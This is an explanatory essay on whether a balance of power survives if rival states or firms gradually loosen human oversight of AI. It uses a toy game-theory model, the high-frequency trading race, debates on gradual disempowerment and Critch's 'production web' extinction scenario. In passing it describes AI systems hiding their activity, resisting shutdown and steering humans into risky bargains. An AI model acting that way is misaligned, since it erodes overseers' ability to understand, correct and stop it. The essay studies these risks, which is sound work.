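# Does a balance of power survive if every actor loosens human oversight of AI, and do people stay in control?

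## The two claims and the ideas behind them

A balance of power exists when no state, company or army is strong enough to impose its will on the rest. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) put their hopes in such a balance because it would keep the owner of the best systems from dictating to everyone else. Human oversight of AI is a separate concern, about whether people can still understand, correct and stop what AI systems do. Rivals might keep each other in check while they all let AI act with less supervision, and the dispute is over how much harm that would do.

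### Two ways out of the same world

Imagine four countries of similar strength, none of which could force terms on the other three. In each country, officers, scientists and bankers work with AI that drafts their plans and tests them overnight. These people are augmented humans, meaning that AI extends what they can do but they still make the decisions.

In one scenario, a single country changes its rules to let its AI order weapons, move troops and set research budgets without anyone's approval. It can then do in an afternoon the planning that takes its neighbours a fortnight. The neighbours know who made the change and roughly when, so they can respond with threats, copy the move or offer a treaty, though all of these may fail.

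In the other version, the four countries hand decisions to AI gradually, so there is no identifiable date on which people stop deciding. One year they all stop asking an engineer to approve minor software fixes, since the engineer almost never refuses. The next year they raise the sum below which AI can buy supplies by itself. Then they let AI plan patrol routes, write the first draft of the budget, and later write most of the second draft. Each step saves money, and each government can point out that the other three have done the same. After twenty years ministers still sign things, but each signature covers several thousand choices that no official has read, and the officials who could have worked out an alternative have retired.

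The reassuring claim is that the balance of power between the four countries still holds. They all loosened oversight together over those twenty years, so none gained an edge, and each is still protected from domination by the others. The worry is that the people inside these countries have lost control. They are about as powerless as if their government had handed everything over to AI in a few months, and nothing happened along the way that would have made anyone object.

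Both claims can be true. People in all four countries can become less able to make their own decisions at the same time, without changing the countries' relative power. Similarly, two chess players who both start copying an engine's moves remain evenly matched, though neither is choosing moves any more.

A small part of the slower story has already happened in AI research. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper on an AI system whose developers worked with AI agents, reports that people made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and 85.5% of those about methods and parameters. Over four weeks, though, the median number of actions the agents took per prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5. The researchers kept their authority, but each decision came to depend on more work than one person could inspect. Because this was one project over one month, with no rival involved, it illustrates the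 mechanism but doesn't prove anything about its spread.

### The terms

Several of these words have looser meanings elsewhere, so it helps to fix them.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A company, state or armed force that competes with others and uses AI | A supermarket chain that sets its prices with AI |
| Power share | One actor's part of the total power that all actors hold, as a percentage | The chain's 30% of a town's grocery trade |
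| Balance of power | A state in which no actor is strong enough to impose its will on the rest | Three chains, none of which can set the town's prices alone |
| Augmented human | A person whose abilities AI extends and who still makes the decisions | A pharmacist who checks drug interactions with AI, then decides what to hand over |
| Autonomy | How much an AI system decides and does without a person's approval | A car that changes lanes by itself has more of it than one that only beeps |
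| Human oversight | People's practical ability to understand, approve, correct and stop what an AI system does | A driving instructor with a second brake pedal and an eye on the road |
| Human control | People's ability to decide outcomes and to reverse them, whether or not they do the work themselves | A homeowner who cannot lay bricks but can choose the extension, or have it torn down |
| Aligned AI | AI that reliably pursues what the person or group it serves intends | A navigation app that takes the driver's preferred route, not the one past a sponsor's shop |
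| Defection | One actor's identifiable switch from AI directed by people to autonomous AI, against what the others do or have agreed | One shop opens on Sunday after the whole street agreed to close |
| Symmetric drift | A gradual loss of human oversight that happens to all actors at about the same pace | Every shop on the street closes ten minutes later each year |
| Trigger | An observable event or measured level that others have reason to answer with action | A smoke alarm |
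| Decisive coalition | A group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision | Two of the three owners of a holiday flat |

The idea of defection fits arms control well. *Introducing Plan A*, which describes a possible agreement between the United States and China on AI, uses the word for breaking the deal. Auditors would sit in data centres and chip factories, and the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites it could inspect. It would then be hard to train a dangerous system in secret. But the shops that close ten minutes later each year have broken no agreement, so an inspector would have no violation to report.

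Oversight and control are the two ideas that people most easily confuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific survey that thirty countries commissioned, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it misbehaves. That is close to what the table calls oversight. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of definition incomplete because it covers people's power over the AI system but leaves out what they wanted to achieve. They give the example of a farmer who has a splendid harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals whose outcome is not already settled, and to achieve them reliably.

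On their account, this takes four things. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later. The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening must work. The means available must be strong and quick enough to deal with whatever gets in the way, a condition they call requisite variety, a term from cybernetics. And the parts of the system must work toward roughly the same ends. The ministers in the twenty-year story can still announce goals, but their loop works poorly because they sense little of what the AI does, most of the deciding happens without them, and few of their staff would know how to intervene.

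Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to somebody and to some level. A minister can lose track of how the army buys boots and still determine how large the army is. So a loss of oversight does not automatically mean a loss of control, and anyone who finds symmetric drift tolerable can use this point to support their view. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related argument that, as automation spreads, people's agency may depend less on approving each action and more on keeping authority over the goals, the limits and the procedures for stepping in. But it adds that people need the information, competence, resources and authority to challenge a decision and end an arrangement they reject. The ministers have kept the authority but little of the information, competence or resources.

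People can also keep formal authority after they have lost real authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the idea of a zone of indifference, the range within which people accept a decision without examining it. When one AI system delegates to another, which delegates to a third, a person who accepts decisions this way may have only nominal authority over the result. At worst, an organisation keeps a human expert in the chain mainly to take the blame. The definition of oversight includes the word "practical" because these problems would not show up in a count of signatures.

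### Why anyone hoped for augmented humans

The best-known case for a world of augmented humans comes from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, who explained it at length in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast. Buterin fears both an AI that kills everyone and a government or company that uses AI to rule everyone. He therefore sees the appeal of what he calls polytheistic AI, in which every country, and perhaps every company and individual, has its own systems, so that nobody can take over. But he doubts that this arrangement would last, because one AI could easily get ahead of the others.

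Buterin then supposes that we avoid these dangers, so no AI kills anyone and no dictator emerges, but machines still improve much faster than people do and become far more intelligent. He argues that individual people would then have essentially no agency and would live as pets. He does not expect superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, to keep taking orders from people who understand less than it does. Any remaining competition would make this worse, because the side willing to hand its decisions to AI would win.

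Buterin argued that if superintelligence is going to run the world anyway, the remaining choice is between an artificial kind and a human kind, and people who want to keep their agency should prefer the human kind. His route begins with tools that keep a person actively involved. He noted that making a specific picture with an image generator can take twenty rounds of redrawing and correction, while someone who only wants to impress can publish the result of a single prompt. Later steps include eye tracking and brain-computer interfaces, and in the last step people merge with AI. Buterin admitted that he could be wrong about the route and wanted people to explore perhaps ten routes at once.

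Buterin has kept to this view. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks* quotes his January 2025 description of AI done right as "mecha suits for the human mind" and reports his warning that building only independent AI risks permanent human disempowerment. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) prefers the image of a bicycle for the mind. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he objected to a developer's autonomous agent in February 2026, saying that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs is bad for the world. That phrase fits symmetric drift rather well, since every approval a country drops lengthens the distance a little.

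Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, thought the hope was probably false. Someone who wants to fly from New York to London as fast as possible does not build an aeroplane around a bird, because the bird would slow it down. By the same logic, the pressures that make an actor adopt AI would later make it drop the human half of the partnership. Buterin replied that intelligence, unlike flight, is hard to specify. Much of success comes from political games, for which evolution has prepared people well. Today's AI also learns from enormous quantities of human text and video, so in a sense engineers are already building AI around humans.

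The reply explains why people might still contribute something now, but it is less convincing about the long run, and Buterin conceded that competition might eventually select against the human element. His contrast between the mecha suit and the independent machine also leaves out a wide range of cases in between. All four countries in the twenty-year story start with augmented humans and could keep calling them that throughout, even as the humans do less each year.

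### Losing control without a revolt

Researchers distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, an AI system works against its overseers, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In the passive kind, people stop exercising the control they have. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this can happen because the system's decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check, or because people trust the system so much that they no longer try. Competition also contributes to passive loss of control, since a company or government may delegate more than it would like in order to keep up. The House of Lords Library gave the same account in a briefing for a January 2026 debate.

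Symmetric drift is mainly a passive loss of control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes reviewers who face more AI output than they can read, and who either approve it without proper review or pass the review to another AI. Both can happen without any AI disobeying. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that people can lose control without AI gaining it. They relate this to work on gradual disempowerment, the idea that piecemeal adoption of AI could leave people unable to steer their own institutions. The two kinds of loss of control can still occur together, because an AI that pursues its own aims can do so more easily when nobody reads its output.

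Less oversight can also be harmless under conditions that Overman and Bayati (2025) identify in *The Oversight Game*. In their model, an AI agent proposes an action and then either goes ahead or asks, while a person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change the action only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing. Overman and Bayati assume that the game has a shared potential, a single quantity that rises by exactly as much as either player gains from changing its own behaviour. With a further assumption about the burden of asking, they prove that any extra autonomy that benefits the agent cannot leave the person worse off.

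That is a real argument for loosening oversight in some places. But Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as specifications that a designer has to build in, and their game has one agent, one person and no competitor. A person facing a foreign rival may choose to trust the system because checking it is slow, whether or not it is trustworthy.

Passive loss of control has been studied much less than active loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* noted this gap but mostly discussed AI that resists control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise describes the passive kind before concentrating on the active one. Losses of control also differ in speed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts a quick, overt takeover with a slow build-up of weaknesses that ends at a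 definite point where control is lost. Symmetric drift may not have such a point.

Whether loosening oversight is tolerable depends on whether shares of power really stay level, whether an actor that keeps people in charge falls behind, and whether the loosening is as even as assumed. It also depends on whether the power of a state or company still belongs to the people in it once AI makes most of the decisions. The comparison with open defection depends on whether people end up just as powerless, and whether anything in the slower process would make them act in time.

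## How power shares stay level while human control falls

Power shares can stay level while people on every side lose control, because a share only measures one actor's power relative to the others'. A small model with two actors makes this precise and helps explain why both might keep loosening oversight. The model is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers are round ones chosen for easy arithmetic, not real measurements.

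### The model

Each actor chooses a level of autonomy, a, between 0 and 1. At 0, people approve everything the AI does, and at 1 the AI never has to ask. Actor 1's power share is

s₁ = e^(2·a₁) / (e^(2·a₁) + e^(2·a₂))

where e is the constant 2.718. Actor 2 has the rest. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(2·a₁) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−2·(a₁ − a₂))), and in this form the two levels appear only as a difference. When they are equal the difference is zero and each actor has half the power, whether both are at 0, at 0.4 or at 1. If actor 1 goes to 1 while actor 2 stays at 0, actor 1's share is 88.1%. The 2 in the exponent sets how large a handicap it is to keep people in charge, which is itself in dispute.

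Actor 1's payoff, meaning how well off it considers itself, is

100·s₁ − 30·(a₁ + a₂)

The first term is its power share in percentage points. The second is the human control it has lost, which includes the autonomy of the rival's AI as well as its own, because one side's AI autonomy can take choices away from people on the other side. If one country's AI moves patrols and places orders within minutes, ministers next door have only minutes to answer, whatever rules they set for their own systems. They may also find that nobody across the border can explain what is happening or stop it.

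Power shares depend on the difference between the two levels, and the loss of control depends on their sum. When both levels rise together, the difference stays at zero and the sum grows.

Suppose for now that each actor can only choose 0 or 1. In each cell below, actor 1's payoff comes first.

| | Actor 2 at 0 | Actor 2 at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor 1 at 0** | 50, 50 | −18.1, 58.1 |
| **Actor 1 at 1** | 58.1, −18.1 | −10, −10 |

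This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each actor does better by moving whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither moved. If actor 2 stays at 0, actor 1 gets 58.1 by moving and 50 by staying. If actor 2 moves, actor 1 gets −10 by moving too and −18.1 by staying. Moving is about 8 points better in either case, and actor 2 has the same payoffs. Both therefore move, and each ends up 60 points worse off than if neither had, with the shares still at 50–50.

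If the two actors can also choose levels between 0 and 1, they can still settle only at 1. Whatever level below 1 the rival chooses, an actor does best by choosing a higher one. Against a rival at 0, for example, the best level is about 0.75, which yields 59.3. Beyond that point, the extra share is worth less than the extra loss of control.

### Ten small rounds

The four countries in the twenty-year story raised autonomy in steps rather than going from 0 to 1 at once. We can imitate this by having actor 1 raise its autonomy by 0.1, having actor 2 match it, and repeating this ten times.

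| Moment | Autonomy | Power shares | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 and 0 | 50–50 | 50 and 50 |
| Actor 1 moves | 0.1 and 0 | 55–45 | 52 and 42 |
| Actor 2 matches | 0.1 and 0.1 | 50–50 | 44 and 44 |
| After five rounds | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50–50 | 20 and 20 |
| After ten rounds | 1 and 1 | 50–50 | −10 and −10 |

Actor 1's first step raises its share by 5 points and lowers its control by 3, for a net gain of about 2. The same step lowers Actor 2's share by 5 points and its control by 3. Actor 2 then matches the step, because regaining 5 points of share outweighs losing another 3 of control. The shares return to 50–50, but each actor now has 6 points less control than at the start.

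Every later round works the same way, because the shares depend only on the difference in levels. With each step, the actor that takes it gains 2 points and the other loses 8. Over ten rounds each actor takes ten steps, so each gains 20 points, loses 80, and falls from 50 to −10. Neither ever leads by more than 55 to 45. An observer who tracked only the balance of power would have seen ten small shifts, each soon reversed.

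Actor 1 is rather short-sighted. If it had expected actor 2 to match its step, it would have compared 44 with 50 and stayed where it was. But foresight only helps if holding back makes the rival hold back too. Actor 2 gains about 2 points from its step whether or not actor 1 has taken one, so an actor that expects its rival to move anyway has no reason to wait.

Game theorists' standard solution is to make restraint conditional. Suppose payoffs arrive every round, nobody knows which round will be the last, and each actor holds back as long as the other does but immediately matches any step the other takes. Whoever moves first then gets 2 extra points for one round and 6 fewer in every round after it. Moving first is not worthwhile unless an actor values each round at less than about a quarter of the one before. Conditional restraint fails if the last round is known, because both actors would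 gain by moving in that round whatever the other did, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before.

Handing decisions to machines might make such promises easier to keep. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which players had to reach a common target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded more often when the players chose or programmed an agent to act for them, apparently because this committed them to a plan. In other experiments covered by the review, delegation made people more dishonest. These were games among individuals, so they are only weak evidence about states, but the results on common targets suggest that more autonomy does not always reduce cooperation.

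The ten-round slide therefore happens only if the actors look just one step ahead, cannot see each other's steps soon enough for the threat of matching to deter them, or don't trust each other to stop.

### Who bears the loss

The model also assumes that each actor's autonomy harms both of them equally. Suppose instead that each bears only the loss it causes itself, so that actor 1's payoff is

100·s₁ − 60·a₁

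If both actors go to 1, they still end at −10 each, as before. But an actor that takes a first step of 0.1 now gains 5 points of share and loses 6 points of control. If it goes all the way to 1 alone, it ends at 28.1, well below the 50 it gets by staying at 0. Neither actor leaves 0, because any increase in autonomy loses more control than it gains in share. An actor gains share fastest when the two are level, and even then it gains only 50 points per unit of autonomy while losing 60 points of control.

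An actor gains from a first small step toward autonomy if that rate of 50 exceeds the part of the loss it bears from its own autonomy. In the shared version this part was 30. If the total harm stays at 60 and only the split changes, the actor gains from the step as long as it bears less than five-sixths of the harm it causes.

The result also depends on how much the actors value control. The middle columns of the next table show how many points an actor loses for each full unit of its own autonomy and for each full unit of its rival's.

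| Case | Loss from own autonomy | Loss from rival's autonomy | Net gain from a first step of 0.1 | Where both end | Payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | 30 | 30 | +2.0 | 1 | −10 |
| Private loss | 60 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | 50 |
| Private loss, control valued less | 35 | 0 | +1.5 | 1 | 15 |
| Shared loss, control valued more | 55 | 55 | −0.5 | 0 | 50 |

The third case shows that actors who bear their own losses can still give up control they value. Each would rather have 50 than 15, but at every step the extra share of power seems worth more than the control lost, and then the rival's matching step takes the extra share away. In the last case the loss is fully shared, and neither actor loosens oversight because both value control highly enough.

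Real losses of control are probably a mixture of private and shared. If a finance ministry no longer understands its own budget, the loss is mostly private, because its neighbours still understand theirs. The shrinking time that ministers have to respond to a neighbour's AI is a shared loss. The payoff also depends on whose control it counts. An actor's choices reflect what its leaders care about, and leaders who remain comfortable while their staff or citizens lose influence may put the loss at 35 when the people below them would put it at 60.

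The temptation to move first is stronger with more actors if the harm spreads across all of them. Suppose there are four equal countries, and each unit of AI autonomy in any one of them lowers human control by 15 points in all four, so the total harm is still 60. A country that raises its autonomy by 0.1 before the others do increases its share of power from 25% to 28.9% and loses 1.5 points of control. Its net gain of 2.4 points is larger than in the two-actor version, mainly because three-quarters of the harm now falls on others. If all four raise autonomy to 1, each still has 25% of the power but has lost 60 points of control.

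Equal steps toward autonomy also preserve an unequal split of power, provided that a given lead in autonomy multiplies the ratio between the actors' shares, as it does in the model. If one actor starts with 70% and the other with 30%, they stay at 70–30.

### The speed race in automated trading

Stock trading is a real example of rivals spending heavily on an advantage that kept cancelling out. A futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trades in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index trades in New York. When the Chicago price jumps, offers to sell the fund in New York are briefly out of date. The first trader to reach those offers can buy at the old price and sell at the new one.

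Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured these moments. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the typical profit from one opportunity hardly changed. Traders had become many times faster, but the extra speed only let them keep competing. Some of it was very expensive. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a privately built $300 million cable, opened in 2010, that cut about three milliseconds from the round trip between Chicago and New York.

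Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If both firms stay slow, both keep their profits. If only one invests in speed, it profits from the other's outdated offers. If both invest, both pay for the equipment and competition removes the gain. The firms rank these outcomes in the same order as the actors in the two-actor model, but each firm pays for its own cables, so the trading race resembles the third case in the table above. This cost did not stop the race because it was smaller than the advantage each firm hoped for.

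A later paper, *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021), used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, covering 43 trading days in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data omit, so they showed when several firms raced for the same outdated offer and all but one arrived too late. Such races happened about once a minute in the shares of a typical large British company. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but was processed first by chance.

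These races made up about 22% of trading volume in the 100 largest companies. An average race was worth about £2, but the researchers estimate that the total across the world's stock markets was around $5 billion a year. Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses, so they were mostly beating one another, by margins that no customer could notice.

People who were not racing also paid part of the cost. Anyone who leaves an offer open risks a faster trader taking it before they can update it, so they ask for a slightly better price to cover that risk. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that trading rules which ended these races would lower investors' cost of trading by 17%. The two-actor model does not include such bystanders. If it did, the actors would have even less reason to stop, because some of the harm would not count in either actor's payoff.

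The race has continued since. In *Nanosecond Microstructure*, Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp timed reactions in a European index future on the German exchange Eurex between January and August 2025. The fastest group most often responded in 0.11 to 0.12 microseconds, and the researchers think a hundredth of a microsecond can decide who is first in the queue. The three studies measured how long an opportunity lasts, how much the winner wins by, and how quickly a machine reacts, each in a different market, so their numbers do not form a single trend. In Chicago, *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found that orders reached the exchange within microseconds of one another. It treats races as the leading explanation, but public data omit the failed attempts that would settle the question.

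The prize in a race can shrink. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studies cryptocurrency traders who profit when an indirect route from one currency to another is cheaper than the direct one. Their trades became faster over the years, as in Chicago and New York, but the profit on each fell. Such a race may end because there is less and less to win. Competition for power is less likely to end that way because actors' shares always add up to 100%, though actors could come to care less about having a larger share.

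### Where the parallel stops

The trading race is good evidence that relative gains can cancel while the cost of pursuing them remains. It is much weaker evidence about human control. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a light, so nobody was approving individual trades even at 97 milliseconds. People had already been taken out of those decisions before the measurements began. Machines then competed with each other, but people still chose the strategies, set the limits and could switch everything off, as some firms did during the flash crash of May 2010.

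It is also uncertain whether the firms' positions stayed level, because Budish and colleagues measured the size of the total prize rather than each firm's share, and the London data cover a single autumn. Three firms won 55% of the races, which suggests that many others had given up or had never been able to compete. The leaders could stay even with one another while the gap between them and everyone else grows, and the same could happen among states.

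Control is also harder to recover than money. A trading firm that regrets leasing a cable can cancel the lease. An actor in the model can likewise return from 1 to 0 at any time and recover everything, but a government whose experienced officials have retired cannot. The model is therefore too optimistic about the end of the slide, because two actors who agreed to go back might no longer be able to.

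The largest difference is that every trading firm works under an exchange, which can change the rules for all of them on the same day. Aldridge describes two ways to do this. An exchange can collect orders for a short interval and treat them as simultaneous, so that arriving a microsecond earlier gives no advantage. It can also delay all incoming orders equally, as the American exchange IEX does by 350 microseconds. The first method has a drawback. When Taiwan's exchange replaced it with continuous trading in 2020, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade.

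Eurex used this kind of authority in a dispute over trading speed. According to Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, the French firm Mosaic Finance complained that some traders were sending streams of malformed data in advance so that their orders could start up to 6.4 nanoseconds sooner. Eurex denied that it was banning anything, but it announced that from 20 April 2026 its traffic limits would count all such data, for every member. States that compete over power have no such authority above them, so they would have to write a similar rule themselves, and each would need a way to know that the others were following it.

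## Whether keeping people in charge costs an actor its position

In the two-actor model, an actor that kept people in charge while its rival switched to full autonomy ended up with 12% of the power. That result follows from an assumption about how much human oversight handicaps an actor, and nobody has measured the real handicap. A large one would give every actor a strong reason to loosen oversight. If it is close to zero, an actor can keep people in charge without losing much power, whatever its rivals do, and a drift by all actors toward looser oversight would need some other cause, such as misplaced trust.

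Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's work, and that decision-makers who resist replacing people with AI will eventually lose out to those who don't. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers even this too cautious. He argues that anyone who insists on staying involved in decisions will lose in the market and in the competition for resources, even if every AI follows its instructions and none of them conspire. He doesn't estimate how quickly they would lose, or by how much.

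### Team A and team B

In an online discussion of the paper, one of its defenders illustrated the argument with a thought experiment. Two teams of people and AI compete, both starting with people in charge. Each team decides whether to keep its people in charge for the next week, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B ask for the same thing, on the condition that they are sure to stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

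The argument is that B's AI has fewer plans to choose from. Every plan open to B is also open to A, so A can't do worse, and it does better whenever the most effective plan involves sidelining people. A's advantage could be enormous or barely detectable, but B is eliminated either way under the rule that only the stronger team survives.

A sceptic in the same discussion thought the model reasonable but proposed several changes. It should allow for the possibility that both teams survive, and then track how much power B loses relative to A and whether B keeps losing more. The contest should start when AI begins to improve very rapidly, with a random head start for one team. A should care only that AI systems descended from its own end up with power, while B should want as many resources as possible under its people's control. B should also ask its AI to make its people as powerful as possible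 on average, instead of demanding certainty. This last change helps B a good deal, because a guarantee can require B to give up far more than good odds would.

The sceptic argued that if the AI is aligned, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does, building the same factories and making the same deals at the same speed. The only differences are that B's AI defers to B's people about what the resources are eventually for and spends a tiny fraction of them on keeping people alive. B would then lose almost nothing, and if only one team could win, B's chance would be almost 50%. This argument is close to what researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with aligned AI can copy whatever works for a competitor.

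The sceptic estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of the world's output. Another participant objected that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take closer to all of it. That objection is fair for the early years, but it weakens as output grows, because today's standard of living would take only a tenth of an economy ten times as large.

If alignment is unsolved, B has to spend time on it. The sceptic guessed that one month of extra work, beyond whatever A does for commercial reasons, might give B a 50% chance of success. Success includes getting the AI to actively try to preserve people's power and improve its own alignment. B would be so rushed that it would have to rely partly on AI that may not be trustworthy to do this work.

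Suppose B's lead is equally likely to be anything between −3 and +3 months, where a negative lead means that B is behind. Without a delay, B wins whenever its lead is above zero, which is half the range. After a month's delay, B needs an original lead of more than one month, which covers two of the six months, so its chance of finishing first is 1/3. B also needs the alignment work to have succeeded, which has a chance of 1/2, so its chance of both is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

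B's people don't keep control in the other five-sixths of cases. A finishes first in four-sixths of all cases, and B finishes first with AI it failed to align in the remaining sixth. B loses one-sixth of all cases to the delay and another sixth to the failure rate.

These numbers are guesses, and B's chance depends heavily on them. If either actor could lead by up to 12 months, the same month of work would leave B with a 23% chance. If alignment took three months and neither actor could lead by more than three, B would have no chance.

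The sceptic concluded from the 1/6 that B has two problems in this case. It may fail to align its AI, and A's people don't care about keeping control. If A's people did care, the two teams could agree to both take the month. Neither would then gain on the other, and whichever finished first would have a 50% chance of aligned AI, so the chance that the winning team's people stay in charge would rise from 1/6 to 1/2.

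The defender argued that A's people would not care because leaders who put their immediate political survival first tend to keep their positions, and they may feel powerful while handing over more and more decisions. The sceptic expected selfishness to have the opposite effect, since shareholders and board members want to keep their power and would vote against arrangements that take it from them. The sceptic's argument is more convincing for a loss they can see coming within a year than for one spread over twenty years.

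### One payment or many

The sceptic thought much of the disagreement depended on whether the alignment tax is temporary. An alignment tax is the performance an actor gives up to keep its AI aligned. The sceptic expected B to lose performance once and then compete on equal terms, while the defender seemed to expect the loss to continue.

To see why this matters, suppose A and B start with equal power, using invented numbers. In one case, B loses 10% of its resources at the start and then grows as fast as A. In another, B loses nothing at the start but grows by 4% a week while A grows by 5%.

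| Time | B's share after a single 10% loss | B's share if it grows 4% a week against A's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 47% | 50% |
| After one year | 47% | 38% |
| After two years | 47% | 27% |
| After five years | 47% | 8% |

After the single loss, B has 0.9 units of power to A's 1, so B's share is 47% of the total. Both then grow at the same rate, so the share stays at 47%. In the other case, B grows 4% a week and A grows 5%, so the ratio of B's power to A's is multiplied by 1.04/1.05, or about 0.99, each week. After 52 weeks the ratio is 0.61, and B's share is 0.61/1.61, or 38%.

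B still grows more than sevenfold in absolute terms over the first year, and its people might feel that things are going splendidly. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wiblin in an interview that something similar happened to the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new source of wealth. Their relative position could therefore decline without anyone taking their land. Supervision didn't cause this, though, so the example illustrates the arithmetic of relative decline but offers little evidence about whether human oversight weakens an actor's position.

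The two kinds of loss are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Eleven weeks of the slower growth set B back as much as the single 10% loss, so a tax that falls to zero after a few months is effectively a one-time loss. But B can't keep its position if the tax lasts as long as the growth does.

The tax may be temporary because aligned AI can help with the next round of alignment. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a scenario in which millions of AI systems work on the problem for years at more than a hundred times human speed. If the first systems are good enough, each generation helps make the next more trustworthy, and mistakes are corrected instead of piling up. Systems that start out bad enough would sabotage the work or contribute little to it. The notes suggest that alignment would tend towards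 one of these extremes, so a long period of mild misalignment is unlikely.

In response, the defender pointed out that an AI can follow its people's wishes and still offer them a bad bargain. For example, it might offer to build a successor that would win the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the people might accept. Taking that risk once may be tolerable, but if they accept seven such offers in a row and nothing repairs an earlier failure, the chance that the latest system is still aligned is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. An actor that refuses such offers has to either spend resources on improving the odds each time or do without the stronger successor.

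So keeping people in charge puts an actor at a temporary disadvantage if trustworthy AI reliably produces more trustworthy AI, but the disadvantage recurs if people have to establish trust in every new generation from scratch. Neither participant had data on this.

### The production web

Competition could also make the disadvantage of keeping people in charge matter, even if no one plans to give up control. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has worked as an algorithmic stock trader, described how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

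In his first story, companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can direct their staff too. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones increasingly trade with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that can run without any outside company. These companies switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow, and auditors lose the records they relied on. People receive plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to persuade a court that anyone has been harmed. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies serve people or just keep them content. By the time everyone is certain that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The story ends with human extinction, as the machines use up farmland,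 drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with the steps rearranged, and every version ends the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and countries with strict rules either relax them or lose significance. A much faster version begins with automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency and within 150 days have deals with almost every major company.

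He calls this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. "Robust" means that it resumes after a disturbance, and "agent-agnostic" means that it hardly matters who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if someone stops to look in a shop window and then catches up, or if the people at the front change places with those at the back.

In the production web, a firm that keeps its slower human managers loses business to one that doesn't, so it either automates too or shrinks. This happens whichever firm automates first. Likewise, either actor could have started the ten-round slide in the two-actor model. If Critch is right, persuading one careful company to hold back achieves little, because its competitors take over its share of the work. He notes that persuading a whole group to skip the restaurant can even be easier than persuading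 one member.

The retellings make it easier to believe that the order of events doesn't matter, but they all assume strong pressure from the start, an assumption that a reviewer of the post singled out. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation, so much of the economy may not make the most efficient change as soon as it becomes available. This friction slows the process and might leave time to respond, but it would stop the process only if it lasted. It may also protect a business that relies on customers' goodwill more than an army facing a faster army.

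### Whether an aligned firm would fall behind

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in the comments on Critch's post. He judges alignment by what an AI is trying to do for its user, as he explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). He argued that, by this standard, the companies in the production web are badly misaligned with their own shareholders, and that this misalignment is why the story ends in disaster.

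An aligned firm would automate just as fully, join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently. Its profits would go to shareholders, who would spend them on what they wanted. Christiano accepted that competition makes firms produce and invest a great deal, but saw no reason why it should determine what anyone does with the proceeds. He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading, and why aligned systems wouldn't work as hard to secure food or oxygen, if these became scarce, as other systems worked to secure electricity for factories.

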